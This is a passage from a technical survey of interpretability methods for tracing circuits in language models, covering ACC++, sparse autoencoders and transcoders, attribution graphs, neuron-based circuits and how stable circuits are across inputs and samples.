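In the two largest models, the routes did worse than random circuits. They did much better on arithmetic in Llama-3.1, scoring 0.22 against 0.75 for random circuits (lower is better). The test favours EAP-IG, which chooses edges using the same kind of corrupted input that the test uses. A head that does the same thing on the original and corrupted inputs takes up space in the circuit without improving its score. This can't explain all of the gap, because a method that found both the important edges and the generic ones should still beat random circuits.

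### Splitting an attention score into signals

*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents attention-causal communication (ACC), a method meant to explain why a head attends where it does. ACC builds on *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024), which used a similar decomposition to trace IOI in GPT-2 small. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved version, ACC++.

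Take a head that attends from a destination token $d$, such as the last "to" in the IOI sentence, to a source token $s$, such as "Mary". Let $x^d$ and $x^s$ be the residual-stream vectors at the two positions as they enter the head's layer. The head turns the first into a query with a weight matrix $W_Q$ and the second into a key with $W_K$. Its attention score is the product of the two:

$$A'_{ds} = x^{d\top}\, \Omega\, x^{s}, \qquad \Omega = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

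The softmax function then converts the scores for all the source tokens into weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ds} = \frac{e^{A'_{ds}/\sqrt{R}}}{\sum_{j} e^{A'_{dj}/\sqrt{R}}}$$

$R$ is the number of entries in a query or key, which is 64 in GPT-2 small.

Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple terms through singular value decomposition. For the query-key matrix, this gives

$$\Omega = \sum_{k=1}^{R} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

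Each term pairs a direction $u_k$ at the destination with a direction $v_k$ at the source, and $\sigma_k$ sets the strength of the pair. The vector $x^d$ is itself the sum of the outputs $o_c$ of all earlier components $c$, so the score splits exactly into

$$A'_{ds} = \sum_{c}\sum_{k} (o_c^{\top} u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k^{\top} x^{s})$$

Each term is the effect of one component's output in one direction. Franco and colleagues call that part of the output, $u_k u_k^{\top} o_c$, a candidate signal. For a head in the tenth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, 118 earlier components and 64 directions give about 7,500 candidate signals at the destination.

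ACC++ runs a second search for signals at the source, using the directions $v_k$. In this search, it removes a candidate by removing what the component wrote in that direction at every source token, because the head divides its attention among all of them.

Some models add constants to queries and keys or rotate them according to the token's position in the text. Franco and colleagues apply these changes to the token vectors instead, so each head still has a single matrix to decompose.

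### Ranking and removing signals

ACC++ looks for a small set of signals without which the head would not have attended to "Mary".

1. For each candidate $i$, compute its contribution $C_{ij}$ to the score of every source token $j$, including the division by $\sqrt{R}$.
2. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight $A_{ds}$, using integrated gradients.
3. Remove the top candidate, recalculate the weight, and continue down the ranking until the weight falls below a threshold $\tau$.

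The ranking in step 2 uses the formula

$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\,\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j p_j(t)\, C_{ij}\Big)\, dt$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the weight on token $j$ when all the scores are multiplied by $t$. At $t = 0$ every source token has the same weight, and at $t = 1$ the weights are the real ones. The bracket compares the signal's contribution to "Mary" with its average contribution to all source tokens, weighted by attention. EAP-IG has to run the network at each step of its path, but here only the softmax changes, so no further runs are necessary.

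A made-up example with two source tokens and three candidate signals shows why the other token matters. The first two columns of numbers are contributions to the scores.

| Signal | "Mary" | "John" | Difference | $\text{IG}_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| Total | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.47 |

The weight on "Mary" is $e^{5}/(e^{5} + e^{1.5}) \approx 0.97$. With two source tokens, the weight depends only on the difference between their scores. Signal 1 makes the largest contribution to the score for "Mary", but it raises the score for "John" by the same amount, so removing it doesn't change the weight. Signal 3 raises the weight on "Mary" only by lowering the score for "John".

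Suppose the threshold is 0.75. Removing signal 2 leaves scores of 3 and 1.5, and the weight on "Mary" falls to 0.82, which is still above the threshold. Removing signal 3 as well makes both scores 3, and the weight falls to 0.5. ACC++ therefore returns signals 2 and 3. If it had ranked the signals only by their contributions to "Mary", it would have removed signal 1 first, with no effect on the weight, and returned all three.

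The original ACC takes competing tokens into account in a simpler way. In a companion presentation, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella define relative attention as the score for $s$ minus the plain average of the other scores:

$$A'_{ds} - \frac{1}{d-1}\sum_{j \ne s} A'_{dj}$$

Here $d$ is also the number of tokens that the destination can attend to. This measure is linear, so it is easy to divide among signals, but it counts every competing token equally. If we add to the example a third source token, "store", and a signal 4 that contributes −10 to the score of "store" and nothing to the other scores, relative attention becomes 9.25. Signal 4 accounts for 5 of that, more than any other signal. But "store" would get little attention even without signal 4, so removing the signal lowers the weight on "Mary" only from 0.971 to 0.964. The softmax-based ranking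 puts signal 4 third, behind signals 2 and 3.

ACC also selects directions and components separately. If one component matters in one direction and another in a second direction, ACC links both components to both directions. ACC++ scores each combination of component and direction, and most of the signals it finds use a single direction.

### From one decision to a circuit

To build a circuit, Franco and colleagues start with the components that directly affect the logit of the answer. For each attention head among them, ACC++ finds the signals behind its attention. Some of these signals come from earlier heads, so the procedure moves to those heads and repeats until no attention decisions are left to explain. Each signal is an edge in the circuit, and the edge records the direction as well as the two components it connects.

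The circuits are much smaller than those from ACC. The figures below are averages over single-input circuits.

| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |

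In these circuits, a head that attends between two different pairs of tokens counts as two nodes. ACC can therefore find 205 nodes in GPT-2 small, which is more than the model's total number of heads and MLP blocks. For the same reason, the 85 nodes from ACC++ can't be compared directly with the 26 heads in the published IOI circuit.

Smaller circuits are an improvement only if the missing parts were unnecessary. They were unnecessary by the test ACC++ uses, because removing the signals still in the circuit is enough to bring each attention weight below the threshold. Franco and colleagues also compared the circuits with published ones and found about as much agreement as for ACC. This comparison is weaker evidence than a faithfulness test, because the published circuits describe whole datasets and a correct circuit for one sentence could differ from them.

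The threshold also affects the size of the circuit. Franco and colleagues set $\tau = k/d$, with $k$ between 1.5 and 2.5. Equal attention would give each token a weight of $1/d$, so the head counts as attending to "Mary" only if the weight is at least about twice that level. They chose the range by plotting attention weights from several models and tasks and finding a bend in the curve that separates nearly uniform attention from concentrated attention. They used 2.5 for IOI in English and 1.5 for a version in four languages.

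The paper describes this as a heuristic. Lower values of $k$ give larger circuits. In the two-token example, $k = 1.5$ sets the threshold at 0.75, and ACC++ returns two signals. With $k = 1.7$, the threshold is 0.85, and ACC++ stops after removing signal 2.

### Describing the signals

ACC++ can also attach a short description to each signal, a step Franco and colleagues automated with two language models. For each signal, they searched 10,000 texts for the token pairs that activate it most strongly. They gave the top 40 examples to one model, which wrote a description. They then gave a second model 20 of these examples mixed with 20 random ones, and it classified which ones fitted the description.

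They counted a description as usable if the judge accepted top examples significantly more often than random ones. For signals from 100 IOI sentences per model, 63% of the descriptions passed in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

A description can pass this test without being precise. For a typical signal in GPT-2 small, the judge accepted about 17 of the 20 top examples but also about 8 of the 20 random ones. Its median accuracy was 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge also saw top examples that the first model had used to write the description, so the test doesn't show how well the description fits new ones. Because a language model judges the descriptions, Franco and colleagues call them suggestive but not conclusive.

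A stronger model wrote the descriptions for the few circuits presented in detail, and another helped pick out the main paths. These diagrams are easier to read than a typical circuit from the automated procedure.

### Causal for attention, not for the output

Franco and colleagues call a signal causal if removing it, together with the other selected signals, would stop the head from attending to the source token. The calculation ends at the softmax that produces this one attention weight and doesn't run the rest of the network, so it can't show whether the model's answer would change.

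The answer might stay the same because other heads do the same job, as the name mover heads do for one another in IOI. The head's attention may also shift to another token from which it copies similar information. What a head copies depends on its values, which the signals don't account for.

The link to the answer can also weaken as the circuit extends back towards the input. Suppose one head attends to "Mary" because of a signal from a second head, and the second head attends to its own source token because of a signal from a third. Without the third head, the second might attend elsewhere and still write the same signal. Each edge would pass the test for attention, but the third head would have no effect on the answer.

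To find out whether signals affect the output, a researcher has to remove them and run the network, as Franco and colleagues did for IOI. Removing signals found by ACC++ changed the models' performance substantially, while removing random signals had much weaker effects. The removals hardly changed the residual stream. Its cosine similarity before and after was about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, so the effect is unlikely to come from pushing the network into an abnormal state. Many of the signals therefore affect the answer, but each one would need its own test.

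### Cost and assumptions compared with patching

| Method | Runs of the network for one input | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | One per edge | Effect on the output of replacing an activation |
| EAP-IG | A few for all edges | Estimate of that effect |
| Information flow routes | One | Closeness of each vector to the sum it joins |
| ACC++ | One | Effect on an attention weight of removing a signal |

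ACC++ does more work than its number of runs suggests, since it must rank thousands of candidates for each attention decision. EAP and EAP-IG are already fast, so ACC++'s main advantage over them is that it needs no corrupted input. This matters most for ordinary prompts, where it is often unclear what a good corrupted version would be. ACC++ also lets researchers trace thousands of sentences separately, and Franco and colleagues used this to group IOI sentences by circuit.

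ACC++ can also find signals that patching misses. In one IOI sentence about Justin and Daniel, the circuit for GPT-2 small included signals that marked "Justin" as a proper noun. Five MLP blocks and one attention head wrote them. Patching with different names would largely miss these signals.

Redundant signals to the same head are also less of a problem for ACC++ than for patching, because ACC++ keeps removing signals until the attention weight falls and so finds all of them. But it has no similar way to find a backup head that is inactive on the input.

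ACC++ explains attention much better than it explains the rest of the network. When a signal comes from an MLP block, ACC++ records the block but doesn't trace what caused its output. This can leave out a lot, since five of the six sources of the proper-noun signals are MLP blocks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses gradients to trace circuits through individual MLP neurons. ACC++ also leaves out signals that work against the attention it is explaining, because it removes the most helpful signals first and stops at the threshold. A circuit found by patching can include these opposing signals.

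ACC++ doesn't use a corrupted input, but it still compares each signal with its complete absence, much as some patching studies replace activations with zeros. A signal that is the same in every sentence can therefore count as a cause of the head's attention. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on whether the researcher wants to explain why the head attends to "Mary" at all or why it does so in this sentence but not in a similar one.

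## Single-prompt graphs built from learned features

ACC++ treats each MLP block as a single node, as do most circuits found by patching. Knowing that a block is in the circuit explains little, because a block has thousands of neurons and contributes to many unrelated behaviours. Splitting it into neurons helps only partly, because many neurons are polysemantic, that is, they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers have therefore trained additional networks to split activations into learned features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Each feature is active on few inputs, so any one prompt involves only a small share of them.

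### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any given token. The constant $b$ is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activation, which keeps most activations at zero.

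In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from such features in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They treated every feature and every error term as a node, then followed the usual pipeline, using integrated gradients to estimate each node's effect.

An autoencoder shows which features an activation contains, but not how an MLP block computed them. A transcoder imitates the block itself. It takes the block's input $x$ and learns to predict the block's output:

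$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates (ReLU sets negative values to zero), and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as accurate as autoencoders with the same number of active features. This may not hold everywhere, since the researchers who released a set of transcoders for Gemma 2 2B found them worse than autoencoders in all six layers they compared, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

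### A replacement model fitted to one prompt

At the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the features in layer $\ell$, then

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

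JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The largest versions had 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. On average, 88 features were active on a token for the small model and 235 for Haiku.

Swapping the transcoder in for all the MLP blocks gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test was a hard one, since it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore fit the replacement to each prompt they study:

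1. Run the original model on the prompt. Store its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and its normalisation factors (the numbers by which the model rescales a vector before a component reads it).
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the cross-layer transcoder.
3. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their stored values.
4. At each layer and token position, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's output.

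Step 4 guarantees that the fitted model reproduces every activation of the original on that prompt, because $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$ whatever the transcoder predicts. Even a transcoder whose features never activated would give an exact match, with the error terms supplying all of the MLP output.

The match also holds only for that prompt. Suppose an MLP block outputs 4, with the features accounting for 3 and the error term for the other 1. If a change earlier in the network lowers the block's real output to 2 and the features' prediction to 2.5, the fitted model outputs 3.5, because the error term stays at 1. So two models that agree on one prompt may still respond differently to changes, or reach the answer by different steps.

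Most of the computing time goes into training the transcoder, before any prompt is studied. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one high-end AI chip for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. Tracing a prompt is then quick. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds graphs the same way but with ordinary transcoders, it took from a few seconds to two minutes, depending on model size.

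### An edge as an activation times a fixed weight

Once attention and normalisation are frozen, the only remaining nonlinear step is each feature's threshold. Before that threshold, a feature's total input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's token vectors and the error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw all of these, together with the output logits, as nodes in what they call an attribution graph. Each edge is one term of the sum and measures an effect on the next feature, whereas the edge scores used in patching measure an effect on the model's output.

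For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ at the same token position, Dunefsky and colleagues show that the edge splits into two factors:

$$A_{s \to t}(x) = a_s(x)\,\cdot\,V_{st}, \qquad V_{st} = d_s^{\top} e_t$$

The source's activation $a_s(x)$ depends on the input. The weight $V_{st}$ is the product of the source's decoder vector $d_s$ and the target's encoder vector $e_t$, and it is the same for every input. (In a cross-layer transcoder, $d_s$ is the sum of the source's decoder vectors for all the layers before the target.)

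In this made-up example, the target is a "say Austin" feature that activates when its total input exceeds 2.5. A "Texas" feature has the decoder vector (2, 1), and the target has the encoder vector (0.5, −0.5), so the fixed weight is $2 \times 0.5 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. On a prompt where "Texas" has an activation of 4, the edge is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. The table gives the edges from three features on four prompts, ignoring normalisation.

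| Source | Fixed weight | Capital of the state containing Dallas | Capital of Texas | Texas, but not its capital | Knitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 0.5 | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 6 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 0 |
| "Capital" | 0.3 | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "Knitting" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Error term | | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
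| "Say Austin" active? | | Yes | Yes | No | No |

An edge like this can change in size from prompt to prompt but never in sign, because activations are never negative. Averaging it over a dataset multiplies the fixed weight by the source's mean activation, so positive and negative scores can't cancel the way they can when researchers average patching scores. This holds only for the direct edge between two features at one position. Information that moves between positions passes through attention heads, and each such path is also multiplied by the head's attention weight, which depends on the input. When several heads carry the same feature, a change in their attention can reverse the sign of the total.

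Dunefsky and colleagues use surnames to explain why the fixed weights between transcoder features are valuable. Patching one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. It can't show whether English surnames would do the same, and the effect of a patch through a real MLP block changes with the input. With transcoders, a researcher can look up the weights instead. In GPT-2 small, the first-layer features with the largest weights to one later feature included one for endings such as "kowski" and "chenko" and another for names such as "Burnett" and "Hawkins", so the later feature evidently responded to surnames in general.

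They found it while trying to work out what a later feature did without reading any text that activated it. They guessed from the weights and activations that the later feature responds to semicolons between academic citations, and the texts that activated it confirmed this.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

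$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

They rank nodes by their influence on the output, keep those that together account for 80% of it, and then keep the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and one in 500 edges. The thresholds are adjustable, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses 80% and 95%. Because the method ignores signs, two strong paths that cancel each other both count as influential.

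Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the share of the input to the important nodes that doesn't come from error terms. In a graph for the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78.

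Pruning lowers these scores because removed nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87, while the default of 80% left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70. A graph small enough to read therefore omits much of what even the fitted model computes.

### What the graph leaves out

Like information flow routes, attribution graphs take attention as given, so they don't show why a head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer "Sally", but it omits the interesting step, which is that a head attended to "Sally" because it had followed "Aunt" before. A graph for the IOI sentence would likewise omit what ACC++ traces, such as why the name mover heads attend to "Mary".

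Inactive features are also missing from the graph, even when the answer depends on their being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that the declining features could have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", so the method sometimes needs a second, contrasting prompt.

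### Testing a graph by changing features

To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues first group features with similar roles into "supernodes". They then change the activation of some features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as predicted. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the result. Reversing the sign of the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The model kept the tens digit and gave the last digit of 9 + 9. This explanation is imperfect, because it predicts 92 when the features for the final 9 are reversed, and the model answered 91.

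Confirming the predicted direct effect of one feature on the next provides little evidence for the graph. Attention stays frozen during these tests, so the effect comes from the same fixed weights that produced the edge, and the prediction is almost bound to be right. Checking the predicted effects further along the path is more informative. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

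A stricter test compares the two models' full responses to the same change. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over the following layers. The direction of the response stayed roughly right over more layers than its size did. Larger transcoders were slightly worse on direction and much worse on size.

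The individual case studies look more successful than these figures suggest, perhaps partly because of how Ameisen and colleagues ran them. For each change, they tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation before the output changed. These tests support broad claims, such as the separate paths for the last digit and the size of a sum, much better than they support individual edges.

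### Why the fixed weights are not a global circuit

Listing the largest fixed weights doesn't give a circuit for all inputs, even though the weights don't depend on the input. Any two features in different layers have a weight between them, whether or not they ever occur together. In the made-up example, "knitting" has the largest weight to "say Austin", but the two features are never active on the same prompt, so the weight never affects what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues call such weights interference. Many of them are large by accident because millions of features share one residual stream.

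They measured this for 1,000 features of the 18-layer model on about 150 million tokens. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together. The strongest weights into a feature for naming games mostly came from features with no clear relation to games.

Their corrections multiply each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average edge, counted only where the target is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) gives more weight to inputs on which the target is strongly active, since weak activations are often harder to interpret:

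$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st}, \qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

For the four prompts in the example, with target activations of 3, 4, 0 and 0, the results are:

| Source | Fixed weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.57 |
| "Capital" | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| "Knitting" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

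After the correction, most of the strongest connections into the real game-naming feature made sense. But both measures depend on a dataset, unlike the fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues found that many tiny weights had large TWERA values, so the correction does more than remove interference. The correction also misses inhibition. If a "France" feature always kept "say Austin" off, the two would never be active together, so their connection would score zero despite its importance. Neither measure includes information that moves through attention heads.

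Restricting the inputs worked better for a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining fixed weights were easy to interpret. For example, features for answers ending in 5 received input from features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. This gave them a global circuit for addition that extended the graph for 36 + 59. But addition is unusually convenient because a researcher can list every input and plot exactly when each feature is active.

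### Merging circuits over many examples

Marks and colleagues combine examples in a more familiar way, by averaging each feature's estimated effect. If $s(f, t; x_i)$ is the effect of feature $f$ at token position $t$ in example $i$, they use one of two averages:

$$\text{aligned: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(f, t; x_i) \qquad\qquad \text{not aligned: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_t s(f, t; x_i)$$

The aligned version is for sentences built from a template, where each position always has the same role, and it treats the same feature at two positions as two nodes. The version for ordinary text adds up each feature's effects over all positions before averaging, so each feature appears in the circuit only once. Opposite effects at different positions can then cancel, though this should be less of a problem than for heads and MLP blocks, since a feature that is off in both the clean and the corrupted run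 contributes nothing to the sum.

On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 feature nodes, including error nodes, explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The comparison favours features, because one error node can contain a whole vector of unexplained activation. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the circuits did much worse.

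The faithfulness test also left out the first two layers. Features in those layers mostly respond to specific words, and the test sentences did not always contain the same words as the sentences used to find the circuit. An explanation of one sentence should include these features, but they are of little use in a circuit for the whole dataset.

Learned features in later layers can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Each feature that promoted "during" was active on only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had more specialised features. Since averaging tends to drop whatever matters on only a few inputs, a dataset-level circuit might omit all of these features even though the model did much the same thing each time.

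Merging graphs therefore requires grouping equivalent features first. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them by hand and found no automatic method that was good enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to group and label the nodes, and tests this on 15 reference graphs for one model. Its grouping doesn't use a feature's layer, token position or connections in the graph, so it could merge features that have similar meanings but different roles.

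Features may not produce more stable circuits than neurons do. Li and Subramani, who chose neurons to study how consistent circuits are across inputs, report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features are no more consistent.

### Using neurons instead

The large advantage of features over neurons in Pythia-70M may have come partly from how neurons were defined. Marks and colleagues counted any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, including coordinates of an MLP block's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* instead uses the values inside the block, just after its nonlinear step, which is the usual meaning of "neurons". In Llama-3.1-8B, circuits for subject–verb agreement built from these values were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from output coordinates.

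Circuits made of neurons were still somewhat larger than those made of sparse autoencoder features until the researchers also switched to estimating effects with relevance patching (RelP), which closed the gap. RelP treats attention patterns, normalisation factors and similar quantities as constants when it calculates gradients. It leaves the forward pass unchanged, so there is no reconstruction error. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them almost eliminated the behaviour.

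The researchers then traced 50 questions about state capitals one at a time. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the automatic method found 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 that had informative descriptions. These 23 neurons fell into the same groups that Anthropic had found with features in a different model, such as "Texas" and "say Austin". Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

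The researchers also tested the most important "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions. Changing this one neuron made the model answer most of them with the state instead of its capital. A researcher can thus use a graph for one prompt to form a hypothesis, then test it on many other prompts without averaging any scores.

Shabalin and Piotrowski reported in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one neuron. In 13 publicly available transcoders, neuron features were a small part of all features but about half of the active ones in late layers. In attribution graphs for 12 of the 13 transcoders, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers.

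### Does the replacement compute what the model computes?

The main objection to attribution graphs is that they describe a second network, which may reach the same answer in a different way. (Query circuits avoid this by using only the model's own components.) Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their own work. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in the first layer. The resulting graph was shorter and clearer, but it hid how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced one another over several layers. If the original model relies on that reinforcement, the shorter graph misrepresents its steps.

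Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about 32,000 features twice from different random starting points. About 94% of the features that were copies of neurons reappeared in the second version, but only about 9% of the others did. Two graphs of the same language model on the same prompt could therefore have quite different nodes just because they use different transcoders. The features that were not copies of neurons also did poorly at predicting how the MLP block responds to small changes in its input.

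High agreement on outputs doesn't answer the objection, because two networks can give the same answers by different steps. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same token as the original in 98.7% of cases. The paper concludes from this that a poor replacement wasn't why a certain circuit was missing from the graphs. The test also used prompts from the paper's own tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of agreement on other text.

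The best reply is that features are easier to interpret and that researchers can check their findings in the original model. People rated the features that Marks and colleagues found as significantly more interpretable than neurons. Marks and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell professions apart, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. When a person inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those related to gender, accuracy on balanced data rose from 62% to 88%. Removing features changes the classifier itself, so this result doesn't depend on the replacement computing the same way as the original.

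Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison partly supports both sides. They kept only the most active neurons and added a trained linear correction to their output. The resulting model matched the original's next-token probabilities better than transcoders did, but it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features at their highest activations, but clearly harder at lower ones. Transcoders also captured specific concepts that neurons did not. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in about 76% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. Neuron features are also much rarer in early layers, so graphs made of neurons and graphs made of features probably differ most there.

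## How much circuits vary between inputs and between samples

Circuits for the same behaviour in the same network can differ because the network may depend on different edges for different inputs, or because the estimated scores may contain errors. A dataset-level circuit can also change when a researcher draws a new sample of inputs, because each edge's average score shifts slightly and edges near the cutoff can enter or leave the circuit.

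### How far an edge's score varies

Méloux and colleagues measured how much exact scores differ between inputs. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small separately on each IOI sentence, then divided the standard deviation of each edge's scores by the absolute value of their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, was often close to 0.5. Because the scores are exact, the spread comes entirely from differences between the sentence pairs.

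If an edge has a mean effect of 0.2 logits and a coefficient of variation of 0.5, and its scores are normally distributed, its effect is between 0 and 0.4 logits on about 95% of sentences. But an edge that scores 1 on 80% of sentences and 0 on the rest also has a coefficient of 0.5. The coefficient therefore doesn't show whether most edges vary moderately across all inputs or have no effect on a fifth of them.

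With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues attribute this high relative variation to noise from the gradient estimates. However, EAP scores generally had both a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact scores, and random noise unrelated to the true effects would have raised the standard deviation. A better explanation is that EAP unevenly underestimates many effects. If it misses an edge's effect on some sentences but not others, the mean falls and the edge looks less consistent than it is.

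### Edges near the cutoff

Averaging removes most of this spread. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the error in an average over 100 inputs is $0.5/\sqrt{100}$, or 5% of the mean. Over 1,000 inputs it is about 1.6%.

Even a precise estimate of each edge's mean score may not be enough to select a circuit reliably, because selection compares edges with one another. Suppose two edges have true means of 1.00 and 0.97, and the cutoff falls between them. If their errors are independent, the weaker edge will outrank the stronger one in about a third of samples of 100 inputs and about 9% of samples of 1,000. If the standard deviation of an edge's scores across inputs equals the mean, as it roughly does for many EAP scores, these figures rise to 41% and 25%.

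In a graph with tens of thousands of edges, many edges can have scores close to any cutoff. The Jaccard index also falls quickly when some edges replace others. Two circuits of 1,000 edges that share 900 have a Jaccard index of $900/1{,}100$, or 0.82.

### Why the bootstrap looks worse

Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap between circuits found with EAP-IG on different versions of a dataset. They used 100 bootstrap resamples of the original, fresh datasets from a generator, and datasets of paraphrased prompts. The mean overlap was 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size with these overlaps would share about 72%, 88% and 89% of their edges.

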